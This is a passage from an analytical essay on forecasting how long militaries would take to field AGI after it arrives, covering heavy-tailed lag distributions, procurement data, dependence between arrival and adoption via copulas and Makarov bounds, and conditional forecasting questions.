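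Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from connections between components. In their simulation of a 300-component system, an overrun in one component spreads to every component that depends on it. The total costs of 5,000 simulated projects were consistent with a power law. But they had given one component 75 dependents and another 25, based on earlier studies of real systems, so part of the extreme behaviour was built into the simulation. The mechanism would plausibly apply to an AGI that an army has to connect to hundreds of older systems.

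*Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) finds something similar for time. In its formula, the typical delay of a whole project grows as the number of activities to the power 0.2, so ten times as many activities would make the delay only about 60% longer, other things being equal. The length of the longest activity normally matters much more.

Completed weapons programmes show less of a tail than software costs. *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) covers over 200 major American programmes and variants going back to the 1960s. They took an average of 6.9 years to go from formal start to initial capability, with a median of 6.6. (GAO's average is much longer, but it covers only current programmes.) If the durations were lognormal, a mean so close to the median would imply a log-spread of only about 0.3 and a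 90th percentile of just under 10 years. Growth over the original schedule was more skewed, with a median of 15.4% and a mean of 31.3%. The slowest programme in each category took more than twice as long as that category's median.

Dwyer's data leave out cancelled programmes and count active ones at their planned dates, so they underrepresent long durations for the same reasons as GAO's data. GAO expects its average to rise, partly because several delayed programmes still have no new delivery dates.

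The way analysts measure delay can also hide the tail. *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2023) studied 120 major programmes and left out 26 terminated ones. For programmes that began in the 1990s and 2000s, median schedule growth was 21% and the mean was 32%, and the paper found no significant change between the 1970s and the 2010s. But it divided each delay by the programme's final duration. A programme that takes twice as long as planned therefore scores 50%, one that takes ten times as long scores 90%, and none can exceed 100%. Early finishes have no such limit, and a programme that takes a third of its planned time scores −200%. Anyone who fits a curve to these percentages should first convert them to ratios of actual to planned time.

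Analysts of defence costs don't agree on the shape of the tail either. Smart (2012), in *The Fractal Nature of Cost Risk*, argued that cost growth follows a power law and that a lognormal understates the extremes. Smart (2017) reports that 112 data points on cost growth closely follow a lognormal. Marquis, White and colleagues, in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108*, found that a lognormal fitted cost growth in about 60 military aircraft programmes slightly better than a Weibull. These samples are too small to establish the tail's shape, because 112 cases will contain on average about one beyond the 99th percentile.

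For a single weapons programme, a lognormal with a log-spread between 0.5 and 1 seems a reasonable starting point. This spread is wider than Dwyer's figures imply because it allows for cancelled programmes and for the years before a programme formally starts. None of the schedule data supports a Pareto exponent as low as 1, but that value is still useful for testing how much a conclusion depends on the tail.

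### Whether war or rivalry cuts the tail off

A natural objection to all of these curves is that no army would leave AGI unused for 40 years while a rival was using it. War can speed up adoption. *Buying for the Right Battle* (Etemadi, 2020) reports that the Pentagon's rapid acquisition offices typically deliver interim solutions within two years of a request.

To quantify the objection with invented numbers, suppose that a war starts with a 2% chance each year and that the army always fields AGI within two years of the outbreak. The lag can then exceed 40 years only if there is no war in the first 38, which has a probability of 0.98³⁸, or 46%. For the Pareto lag, the chance of waiting more than 40 years falls from 8.75% to about 4%. The chance of waiting more than 350 years falls from 1% to about 1 in 100,000, and the mean becomes finite. A steady risk of war therefore almost eliminates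 lags of several centuries but only about halves the chance of a lag of more than 40 years.

Even that probably overstates the effect of war. Etemadi warns that accelerated programmes compete with others for resources, so some systems the forces still need arrive later and in smaller numbers. An interim solution for a few units may also fall short of the stated scale. In a shorter version of the study, Etemadi (2021) cites an argument that institutions delayed even the MRAP, an armoured vehicle built to protect American troops from mines and roadside bombs. Officials first had to confirm that the need was urgent and decide whether they were buying for that threat or for the long term.

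More money doesn't seem to shorten the lag much either. Dwyer found that programmes begun while the defence budget was rising, as it was during the Vietnam War and after the attacks of September 2001, took 9.6 months longer on average than those begun while it was falling. The difference was not statistically significant, and a rising budget is only a rough sign of urgency, but the result doesn't support the idea that wartime spending speeds up adoption.

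In peacetime, inertia and cancelled programmes lengthen the tail, and uncertainty about that inertia is enough to make it heavy. An exponential lag with a known yearly rate of adoption has a light tail. But suppose the planner is unsure of the rate and gives it an exponential distribution of its own, with a mean of 1/7 per year. Averaging over all the possible rates gives

P(L > x) = 7 / (7 + x).

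The median is still 7 years, but the 90th percentile is 63 years and the mean is infinite. The long lags come from the possibility that the rate is close to zero, as it would be for an army that keeps cancelling its programmes and feels no pressure to restart them.

A planner who is confident that the rate can't be close to zero can use a lighter tail. That confidence is easier to justify for the United States or China, each of which has a powerful rival, than for a country with no serious enemy. It is also easier to justify for cyber defence, where attacks happen in peacetime, than for a weapon needed only in a major war.

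### Forecasts that stop at 2100

A forecast that stops at 2100 doesn't distinguish later dates from "never". With lags of 1, 3, 7, 15 and 400 years, five of the 25 fielding dates fall after 2100, so the forecast consists of 20 dates and a 20% chance of "not by 2100". It would be the same if the longest lag were 4,000 years, or if the army never adopted AGI.

That does no harm as long as the 20% stays in the forecast, and the median is still 2044. It becomes a problem when an analyst calculates a mean.

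| Treatment of the five dates after 2100 | Mean fielding date |
|---|---|
| Keep the actual dates | 2122.8 |
| Count each as 2100 | 2055.3 |
| Drop them | 2044.1 |

Dropping the late dates makes the mean almost seven years earlier than in the original example, where it was 2050.8 and the longest lag was 40 years. Making the slowest adoption ten times slower therefore appears to bring the mean forward. The median of the remaining dates also moves, from 2044 to 2041.

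A chart that ends in 2100 leaves out different amounts of probability for different curves. With the example's arrival dates, the chance of fielding after 2100 is practically zero for a lognormal lag with a log-spread of 0.5. It is about 2% for a log-spread of 1, 8% for 1.5, and 6% for the Pareto. The last two would look similar on the chart, although the lognormal has a mean lag of 21.6 years and the Pareto has no finite mean.

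The Pareto has a finite mean only because of the cut-off. If an analyst counts every lag above 75 years as 75, the mean is about 14 years. With a cut-off of 750 years, it is about 22. An analyst who reports either mean should therefore state the cut-off too.

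## When early arrival and fast adoption go together

The army example has so far treated the arrival date and the lag as independent, which made the arithmetic easy but may well be wrong. A race between great powers might bring AGI early and also shorten the lag. An early arrival might instead catch the army unprepared and lengthen the lag.

### Two extreme pairings

Suppose we keep the five arrival dates and the five lags, each with a probability of 20%, and change only which lag goes with which date. At one extreme, the earliest arrival always comes with the shortest lag and the latest with the longest. At the other, the earliest arrival always comes with the longest lag and the latest with the shortest.

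| Arrival date | Lag, earliest with fastest | Fielding date | Lag, earliest with slowest | Fielding date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 year | 2028 | 40 years | 2067 |
| 2029 | 3 years | 2032 | 15 years | 2044 |
| 2032 | 7 years | 2039 | 7 years | 2039 |
| 2040 | 15 years | 2055 | 3 years | 2043 |
| 2060 | 40 years | 2100 | 1 year | 2061 |

The median fielding date is 2039 if the earliest AGI arrival dates are paired with the fastest military adoption, and 2044 if they are paired with the slowest adoption or if arrival and adoption are independent. The mean is 2050.8 in all three cases.

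If earlier arrivals always come with shorter lags, the medians add exactly, so a median arrival of 2032 and a median lag of 7 years give a median fielding date of 2039. The fielding dates fall in the same order as the arrival dates, so the third of five arrival dates produces the third of five fielding dates. Every other percentile adds in the same way. For example, the 80th percentiles of 2040 and 15 years add up to 2055.

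The chance of fielding by 2035 is 40% if the earliest arrival goes with the fastest adoption, 28% if arrival and adoption are independent, and zero if the earliest arrival goes with the slowest adoption. The possible fielding dates span 72 years in the first case and only 28 years in the last, where a short lag offsets a late arrival.

### Reasons to expect positive dependence

Rivalry could speed up both the arrival of AGI and its adoption by militaries. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp of experts who expect AI to spread quickly, partly because commercial and geopolitical competition would make adoption more urgent. Competition also draws money into building AI. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

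Competition can also push armed forces to automate when they would prefer to wait. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre said that senior American officers want to keep humans in control but might have to automate anyway to react as fast as an opponent. Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons.

Scharre also gave reasons to expect a long lag. Armed forces are often conservative about such changes, partly because they don't know what will work until they fight a war, and he expects this one to take decades. He puts AI at roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget, so a boom in private investment could bring AGI forward without speeding up military adoption much.

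A shared cause such as rivalry makes the arrival date and the adoption lag dependent only if the planner is unsure about that cause. If the planner knew that a race was coming, both distributions would already account for it, and learning the arrival date would not change the estimate of the lag. If a race is only possible, an early arrival is evidence that one is under way, and so a reason to expect a short lag too.

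The experts who expect rapid spread also argue that AI could help with its own adoption. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks.

That would shorten the lag, but it would do so whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2060. The lag would depend on the arrival date only if an early arrival were also a sign that AI will keep improving quickly afterwards, so that the army soon has much better systems to help it. This seems plausible, but experts disagree about it. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect AI to improve gradually generally think that progress and adoption are tightly linked. People who expect a sudden leap think that capabilities could advance quickly inside laboratories while adoption stays slow.

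### Reasons to expect negative dependence

Lavelle's article also supports the opposite view. He argues that once intelligence is plentiful, physical work will hold armed forces back, so they need to build flexible factories, test ranges and satellite networks before AGI arrives. The earlier AGI arrives, the less of this they will have finished. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about institutions in general. If the AI company leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right, it may arrive before much of the preparation is done.

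Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army will finish its networks and training in 2036. Once it has both this preparation and AGI, it needs two more years to adopt it.

| AGI arrives | Army fields it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2038 | 9 years |
| 2033 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 2040 | 2042 | 2 years |

If AGI arrives before 2036, each year it comes earlier adds a year to the lag, so the fielding date stays at 2038. The weak point is the assumption that the preparation finishes on a fixed date, since an army that saw AGI arrive in 2029 would presumably try to finish sooner.

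Existing commitments could have the same effect. Pruet and colleagues consider the possibility that AI able to make militarily important discoveries needs only the computing power available next year. If so, it could begin to disrupt defence plans decades before current acquisition programmes finish, and the army would have to rethink those programmes while adopting AGI.

The history of electricity gives this view some support. Ding and Dafoe note that factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Most of the productivity gains came after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor, a change that better machine tools and electric storage made easier. If today's AI is already prompting armed forces to make comparable changes, then the later AGI arrives, the more of this work will be done. If they begin only after AGI exists, its arrival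 date makes no difference to how much work remains.

Newer technologies have also tended to spread faster than older ones, which suggests that militaries would take less time to adopt AGI if it arrived in 2060 than if it arrived in 2027.

Sarma and colleagues mention legal, regulatory and strategic limits on access, which are harder to classify. An early AGI might arrive before the company and the government have agreed on terms for military use, which would lengthen the lag. But safety worries serious enough to delay military access might also have slowed the research, in which case late arrival would go with slow adoption.

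These arguments don't settle whether the dependence is positive or negative. The case for negative dependence is most convincing if AGI arrives within the next few years, because an extra year of preparation helps an army little once it has had 25. Uncertainty about rivalry could matter over a much longer period. The dependence may therefore be negative for early arrival dates and positive for later ones.

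### What correlation does to the spread

*Correlation*, usually written ρ, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they always rise together. If σ_A and σ_L are the standard deviations of the arrival date and the lag, the standard deviation of the fielding date, σ_F, follows from

σ_F² = σ_A² + σ_L² + 2ρσ_Aσ_L.

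With both standard deviations at 10 years, the results are:

| Correlation | σ_F² | Standard deviation of the fielding date |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100 + 100 − 100 = 100 | 10 years |
| 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 14.1 years |
| 0.5 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 17.3 years |

At a correlation of −0.5, the fielding date is no more uncertain than the arrival date alone. Correlation does not change the mean, as the National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* notes for project costs, but it can change the median and other percentiles.

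How far they move depends on the case. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements*, a page of its cost-estimating guide, describes a simulation of the cost of producing an airframe. Adding a correlation of 0.9 between related elements raised the median only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion, but raised the 80th percentile by $24 million. GAO concludes that correlation matters much less near the median. But in the army example, pairing the earliest arrivals with the fastest adoption, instead of treating the two as independent, moves the median by five years because both distributions are very lopsided.

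Lopsided distributions also limit how negative the correlation can be. Pairing the earliest dates with the longest lags gives a correlation of −0.66, the lowest possible for these dates and lags. If an analyst enters −0.9 in a simulation program, the program cannot produce samples with that correlation.

A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2050, and the adoption lags for those dates are 12, 2 and 12 years. The correlation is zero, but the arrival date determines the lag. The real relationship might look a little like this if armies are unprepared for early AGI and late AGI arrives in a world without much rivalry.

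### Linking the draws with a copula

A simulation needs a way to link the two draws without changing either distribution. A *copula* does this by describing how the percentiles of two quantities go together. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, give the underlying result, which Abe Sklar published in 1959. For any two quantities there is a copula C such that

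P(arrival by x and lag of at most y) = C(F(x), G(y)),

where F(x) is the chance of arrival by x and G(y) is the chance of a lag of at most y. A planner can therefore keep a published AGI forecast as F and a procurement record as G, and change only C. Under independence, C simply multiplies the two.

The *Gaussian copula* links the arrival date and the adoption lag through a pair of correlated bell curves. The steps below use a correlation of 0.5 and include one set of draws as an example.

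1. Draw two independent numbers from a standard bell curve, say −0.52 for the arrival date and 0.40 for the lag.
2. Replace the lag's number with a mixture of both: 0.5 × (−0.52) + √(1 − 0.5²) × 0.40 = 0.09. Over many trials, the arrival number and the mixture have a correlation of 0.5.
3. Turn each number into a percentile of the bell curve. Here −0.52 is at the 30th percentile and 0.09 at about the 53rd.
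4. Look up those percentiles in the two original distributions. The 30th percentile of the arrival date is 2029, and the 53rd percentile of the lag is 7 years.
5. Add them to get 2036, and repeat the whole procedure several thousand times.

Without step 2, the lag's number would have stayed at 0.40, which is at the 66th percentile and means a lag of 15 years. The early arrival pulled the lag down from 15 years to 7. (The correlation of 0.5 is between the bell-curve numbers. The correlation between the dates and lags themselves will usually be a little different.)

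The *AI 2027* timelines model linked its capability gaps in much the same way, and *Generating S Curves Without External Software* (Cincotta, 2025) uses copulas to simulate costs. In the army example, with a Gaussian copula, the chance of fielding by 2039 is about 28% at a correlation of −0.5, 36% under independence, and about 44% at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.5, the median moves by only one year, to 2043.

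A well-known weakness of the Gaussian copula is that the link between arrival date and adoption lag fades in the tails. The next table shows the chance that the lag is among its longest 10% if AGI's arrival date is among its latest 10%, and the equivalent chance for smaller shares.

| Share of each distribution | Chance if independent | Chance with a Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
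| Last 10% | 10% | 32% |
| Last 5% | 5% | 24% |
| Last 1% | 1% | 13% |
| Last 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

The chance keeps falling towards zero for any correlation below 1. The same numbers also apply to very early arrivals and very short lags. This is a problem if a planner thinks an all-out race is the most likely cause of both, because the link should then be strongest among the earliest dates.

With the same correlation but a t copula with four degrees of freedom (a setting that makes joint extremes fairly common), the chance never falls below about 25%. A Clayton copula links low values most strongly, so it suits a race, while a Gumbel copula links high values most strongly. *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum* (2011) uses both as test cases. Choosing among these copulas would require evidence about extreme arrivals and extreme lags occurring together, which nobody has.

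### A race or slow progress

A planner can also model the shared cause directly. In a simple example with invented numbers, the world is equally likely to be in either of two regimes, a race or slow progress. In a race, AGI arrives in 2027 or 2029 and the army takes 1 or 3 years to field it. Under slow progress, AGI arrives in 2040 or 2060 and the army takes 15 or 40 years. Within each regime, the arrival date and the lag are independent, and each is equally likely to take either of its two values.

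| Regime | Possible fielding dates |
|---|---|
| Race | 2028, 2030, 2030, 2032 |
| Slow progress | 2055, 2075, 2080, 2100 |

Every date in the race comes before 2035, so the chance of fielding by 2035 is 50%. If the planner instead pairs the same four arrival dates and four lags independently, fielding by 2035 requires both an early arrival and a short lag, so the chance is 50% × 50% = 25%.

Independent pairing also gives a 25% chance of fielding between 2041 and 2044, from mixed cases such as an early arrival followed by a 15-year lag. The regime model gives no chance of fielding between 2032 and 2055. A single correlation doesn't capture this pattern well. The date and lag in the regime model have a correlation of 0.69, but a Gaussian copula set to 0.69 gives only about a 37% chance of fielding by 2035.

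The difference is proportionally larger when a race is unlikely. If a race has a 10% probability, the regime model gives a 10% chance of fielding by 2035, while independent pairing gives 10% × 10% = 1%. A ministry that worries mainly about a surprise could therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of ten by using independent pairing.

The same mistake can be hard to spot in pooled forecasts. Suppose one forecaster believes in the race and another in slow progress, and the planner trusts them equally. If the planner pools their arrival dates, pools their lags and then adds the two as if they were independent, the chance of fielding by 2035 is 25%. If the planner works out each forecaster's fielding dates first and then pools those, the chance is 50%. The second method is correct because neither forecaster expects early arrival with slow adoption or late arrival with fast adoption.

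Sarma and colleagues sort views on AGI into broad types. People with one type of view expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s and think rapid adoption is likely, much as in the race regime. But "economic skeptics" may also expect AGI soon while predicting slow adoption, a combination that the two-regime model rules out. If the planner gives this combination a 20% chance and the two original regimes 40% each, the chance of fielding by 2035 falls from 50% to 40%, and the median fielding date moves from 2032 to 2044.

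These jumps are a fair objection to regime models, since the answer depends heavily on which regimes the planner includes. The advantage of regime models is that a staff can sensibly debate the probability of a race, whereas it would struggle to debate the parameter of a copula.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

It is possible to work out how much the dependence could matter without choosing a model at all. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked how high and how low the probabilities for a sum can go when only the two separate distributions are known. Zhang and Richardson credit the first answer to G. D. Makarov, so statisticians call the limits the *Makarov bounds*. For fielding by year t, they are

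lowest chance = the largest value, over all years x, of F(x) + G(t − x) − 1 (or 0% if that is negative),

highest chance = the smallest value, over all years x, of F(x) + G(t − x) (or 100% if that is more than 100%).

In the army example, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032, and the adoption lag has a 60% chance of being 7 years or less. If both happen, the army fields AGI by 2039. The two probabilities add up to 120%, so there must be at least a 20% chance that both happen. The chance that the army fields AGI by 2039 is therefore at least 20%.

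The chance of fielding by 2039 is at most 60%, because the shortest lag is a year and AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2038. The chance is therefore between 20% and 60%, however the arrival date and the lag depend on each other. The two extreme pairings reach these limits.

| Fielding by | Lowest possible chance | Chance if independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0% | 28% | 60% |
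| 2039 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 2044 | 20% | 52% | 80% |
| 2055 | 60% | 64% | 80% |

The highest possible chance that the army fields AGI by 2035 is 60%. Perfect positive dependence, which pairs the earliest arrivals with the shortest lags, gives only 40%. Reaching 60% requires pairing arrival in 2027 with the 7-year lag, which puts fielding in 2034. Arrivals in 2029 and 2032 can then take the 1-year and 3-year lags in either order, and the army still fields AGI by 2035. Perfect positive dependence therefore does not always make early fielding most likely.

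Zhang and Richardson prove that some form of dependence reaches each limit exactly if the arrival date, the lag or both are discrete, as both are here, but the form can differ from date to date. No pairing that gives an 80% chance of fielding by 2044 gives more than 40% by 2035, because reaching 80% by 2044 requires the 15-year lag to follow one of the two earliest arrivals. The last column is therefore not a single optimistic forecast.

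Makarov's original result gave limits on percentiles. For the army, the median could be anywhere from 2034 to 2055. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) explains that inverting the result gives the limits on probabilities. It also widens the bounds to allow for errors in the two distributions, which the ordinary bounds assume are correct. AGI forecasts differ so much that these errors could easily matter more than the dependence.

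The bounds are wide because they allow any dependence between arrival dates and adoption lags. Knowing whether the dependence is positive or negative would narrow them considerably. The probability of fielding by 2039 is between 36% and 60% if early arrivals and short lags go together at least as often as they would by chance, and between 20% and 36% if they go together less often.

### Choosing a correlation that nobody can measure

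An analyst can't measure the correlation between AGI's arrival date and an army's adoption lag, because that would take many pairs of values, and AGI will arrive only once and be adopted by a given army only once. Records of older technologies contain many pairs, but they show how lags differed between, for example, radios and computers, not how the lag for AGI would change if AGI came ten years later. Surveys of forecasters measure only a correlation between opinions, which is whether people who expect early arrival also expect fast adoption.

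Cost estimators face a similar problem because the costs of a weapon's parts can be correlated. Thomas (2013), in *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook*, presents the guide that American defence estimators share. He stresses measuring correlation first and gives 0.3 as the default. GAO accepts that data are often missing and suggests expert judgement. It advises analysts never to ignore correlation, because a nominal value is better than none, and notes that various papers have proposed defaults of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.63.

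Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, shows why the suggestions vary so much. He points out that leaving correlation out means choosing a value of zero. For a project with 100 parts and a true correlation of 0.2, assuming zero understates the standard deviation of the total cost by 78%. An older default of 0.2 came from a graph of this error, which rises steeply until the true correlation reaches about 0.2 and then flattens.

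Smart looked instead for the default correlation with the smallest average error, assuming the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For projects with very many parts, the answer is 0.25 if he measures the error as a share of the true standard deviation and 0.63 if he measures it as a share of the assumed one. Measuring the error in absolute terms gives 0.5.

These results change for a fielding date, which has only two parts, the AGI arrival date and the adoption lag. If both parts are equally uncertain, ignoring a true correlation of 0.2 understates the standard deviation by only 9%. Smart's formulas for two parts give default correlations of 0.46, 0.54 and 0.5, so his three measures nearly agree.

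Using 0.5 without further analysis would still be a mistake, because the correlation for AGI could be positive or negative. Smart assumes a positive correlation, which is reasonable for the parts of one missile because a late budget or a poor contractor affects them all. If the true correlation for AGI were equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the default with the smallest expected absolute error would be zero.

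GAO also describes putting the shared risks into the simulation instead of choosing a correlation. If a risk occurs in a trial, it affects every part that the analyst has assigned to it, which makes those parts correlated. The two-regime model does this with a race as the shared risk. For a planner, it is probably sensible to run such a model alongside Gaussian copulas set to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and see whether the decision changes. If a ministry would do the same thing at a 28% chance of fielding by 2039 as at 44%, it doesn't need to determine whether the correlation is positive or negative.

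## Forecasting adoption conditional on when AGI arrives

Forecasters can avoid choosing a correlation between AGI's arrival date and the adoption lag by estimating the lag separately for each period in which AGI might arrive. A forecaster might expect an army to take nine years if AGI arrives before 2030, but only three if it arrives after 2050. The planner then weights each estimate by the probability that AGI arrives in that period. The estimates already include the forecaster's beliefs about races, unprepared armies and anything else that links the arrival date to the lag.

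### Weighting the answers

The planner combines the answers with the *law of total probability*:

P(fielding by t) = the sum, over all periods, of P(arrival in the period) × P(fielding by t, given arrival in the period).

In the army example, each of the five arrival dates can serve as a period. If AGI arrives in 2027, a lag of 1, 3 or 7 years leads to fielding by 2035, so the chance is 60%. If it arrives in 2029 or 2032, only the lags of 1 and 3 years are short enough, and the chance is 40%. Arrival in 2040 or 2060 is too late. The overall chance is therefore

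0.2 × (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 28%,

which matches the count from the table of 25 dates.

That calculation used the same five lags for every arrival date, but the formula also allows the lags to vary with the date. The next table adds two invented forecasters. The first thinks early AGI would mean a race and quick adoption, and the second thinks it would catch the army unprepared.

| AGI arrives | Chance of fielding by 2035, same lags throughout | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
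|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| 2029 | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 2032 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2040 or 2060 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Neither forecaster had to state a correlation between arrival date and adoption lag. Their answers could also follow a pattern that no single correlation describes, such as long lags if AGI arrives in the next few years, short ones if it arrives in the 2030s and long ones again after 2050.

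With this method, the forecaster calculates the overall distribution of the lag by averaging the conditional distributions, weighting each by the probability that AGI arrives in the corresponding period. If the result differs greatly from the lags in the procurement record, the forecaster should be able to explain why AGI would be different.

If a period spans a decade, such as the 2030s, an army that wants AGI by 2040 might have ten years to field it or only a few months. Forecasters who estimate the chance of fielding by 2040 would have to guess when in the decade AGI arrived. It is better for them to give a lag in years, which the planner adds to each possible arrival date within the period. This assumes the lag is independent of the arrival date within the period. The assumption is safer for narrow periods, but these require more questions. Four periods, with three percentiles and a probability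 of never fielding AGI for each, already require 16 numbers per forecaster and country.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's model and filling in one's own probabilities. An AI researcher could do this for AGI's arrival date, and a procurement officer for the adoption lag in each possible arrival period. Their answers always combine into a valid joint distribution, which isn't true of every choice of correlation. The danger is that the two may imagine quite different worlds when they think about AGI in 2029.

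### Conditional forecasts so far

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested conditional questions on a different subject, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and that would greatly change their estimates. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with checkable answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how their extinction forecasts would change if it did or did not happen.

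The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change the main forecast. A question about an event that would greatly change the forecast still scores low if the event is almost certain not to happen. They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' questions. Among those due to resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant.

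A planner can use the same idea to choose which conditions to ask about. In the army example, the chance of fielding by 2035 is 28%. Learning whether AGI arrives before 2030 would move that chance to 50% if it does and about 13% if it doesn't, an average change of roughly 18 percentage points. Learning whether the lag is three years or less would move it to 60% if it is and about 7% if it isn't, an average change of roughly 26 points. A question about the lag is therefore more informative here, although forecasters spend nearly all their effort on the arrival date.

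The study is weak evidence that conditional questions work for a subject like this one, because it relied on quick answers from eight people about remote dates and small probabilities. The process was also so laborious that McCaslin and colleagues suggest developing only one or two questions per interview in future, though that would probably be enough for a ministry that wants a single lag forecast.

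*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project that compared people who worry about AI risk with people who don't. The most informative questions for the two groups were mostly different. Sceptics would change their minds after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, while the worried group would worry somewhat less if years of progress went by without such demonstrations. A ministry should likewise interview both officers who expect quick adoption and officers who expect decades of delay, since each group may think of conditions that the other would miss.

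Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened part of the institute's study to the public. Anyone can forecast extinction, four of the indicator events, and four *conditional pairs*. In a conditional pair, the forecaster gives one probability of extinction if the indicator event happens and another if it doesn't.

Surveys can also condition on a scenario instead of a date. Respondents might read one page describing a race between great powers and another describing slow, cooperative progress, then estimate the lag for each. This makes the reason for a short lag explicit, but the planner then needs a probability for each scenario and an arrival forecast within it.

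Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters focus much more of their work on conditional questions. They think policymakers have made little use of forecasts partly because someone who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any action would change that chance. A conditional forecast could estimate how AI timelines would differ under various investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They also note that nobody has a model with validated parameters that links technical capability to its effects on society. A model of military adoption would fill part of that gap.

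None of this work uses military adoption of AGI as its outcome. One of the many questions on Metaculus may come close, but a planner will probably have to write a new one.

### Writing the question

A usable question has to fix the event, the armed force, the scale and the clock. One possible version is:

> Suppose that the first AI system to do every mainly non-physical job at least as well as a professional at the 90th percentile arrives between 1 January 2030 and 31 December 2034. A panel of five named specialists will decide by majority whether a system has met this standard and when, and may choose a date in the past. How many years after that date will at least half of the US Army's active combat brigades be using a system that meets the standard to plan operations? Give your 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the chance that this will not happen within 40 years of that date. A brigade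 counts from its first day of use if it is still using the system a year later. Include any time the Army spends waiting for access. Assume nothing else about the world except what arrival in this period would lead you to expect.

Forecasters would answer the same question for arrival before 2030, in 2035–2049, and in 2050 or later. The panel can choose a past arrival date because a company may have the system for months before outsiders know. A forecaster who gives more than a 10% chance to "not within 40 years" should leave the 90th percentile blank.

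The final sentence of the definition is the easiest to overlook. Without it, some respondents would imagine AGI arriving in today's world, while others would imagine the race that had made it arrive early, and the planner would be averaging answers to two different questions.

Several checks can catch answers that contradict one another:

- The probabilities of the periods, plus the chance that AGI never arrives, should add up to 100%.
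- The weighted conditional chances should equal the forecaster's overall chance. Someone who gives 28% for fielding by 2035, but whose conditional answers imply 40%, has to change one or the other.
- The chance of fielding by a given year can't exceed the chance that AGI has arrived by then. In the army example, that caps the chance of fielding by 2035 at 60%.
- The chance of fielding can't fall as the year gets later.
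- The reverse question should have a believable answer. Arrival in 2027 contributes 12 of the 28 points for fielding by 2035. If the army does field AGI by then, there is a 12/28, or 43%, chance that it arrived in 2027. A forecaster who finds that absurd should look again at the inputs.

Answers can pass all these checks and still be wrong. At most one of the four period questions will apply, and its answer may not be known for decades. Sarma and colleagues suggest testing AI forecasters on questions that resolve within six to 24 months and giving more weight to those who do well. They cite a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, which showed that tracking accuracy can identify better forecasters. A military example might be, "If a company releases a new flagship model before next June, how many months will pass before GenAI.mil offers it?" Forecasters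 who do well on that question may not be good at predicting adoption by combat brigades, but the answers would at least identify forecasters who know little about how the Pentagon buys software.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal claim

In the earlier model with two equally likely regimes, AGI arrives by 2029 only in a race, so if it arrives by then, there is a 100% chance that the lag is three years or less. A minister might conclude that bringing AGI forward would guarantee quick adoption.

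However, if a lucky breakthrough brings AGI in 2029 regardless of which regime the world is in, the chance of a short lag stays at 50%. Half the time, the world is in the slow-progress regime, and the army still takes 15 or 40 years to adopt AGI. In the original model, early arrival was a sign of the rivalry and investment that shorten the lag, but the breakthrough produces neither.

Statisticians write the first probability as P(short lag | early arrival) and the second as P(short lag | do(early arrival)), where "do" marks something that a person brings about rather than observes. A planner who learns in 2029 that AGI has arrived should use the first, because the news is evidence of a race, while a minister deciding whether to speed up AGI should use the second.

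Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions so that policymakers can see how their decisions would affect outcomes, but an ordinary conditional forecast doesn't show that. One remedy is to ask forecasters for the lag given arrival in 2029, once with a race and once without, and then weight the two answers by the probability of a race estimated without knowing the arrival date. In the two-regime model this gives 50% × 100% + 50% × 0% = 50%, the causal answer. The remedy works only if the forecasters have thought of every important shared cause.

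### Conditional prediction markets

Most debate about this problem concerns prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The price of a contract is an estimate of the event's probability. In a conditional market, the organisers cancel all trades and refund the money unless a stated condition holds. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to choose policies, a system he calls *futarchy*. For example, a ministry could run two markets on whether it will field AGI by 2035, one conditional on creating an AI command and the other on not creating one, and choose the option with the higher price.

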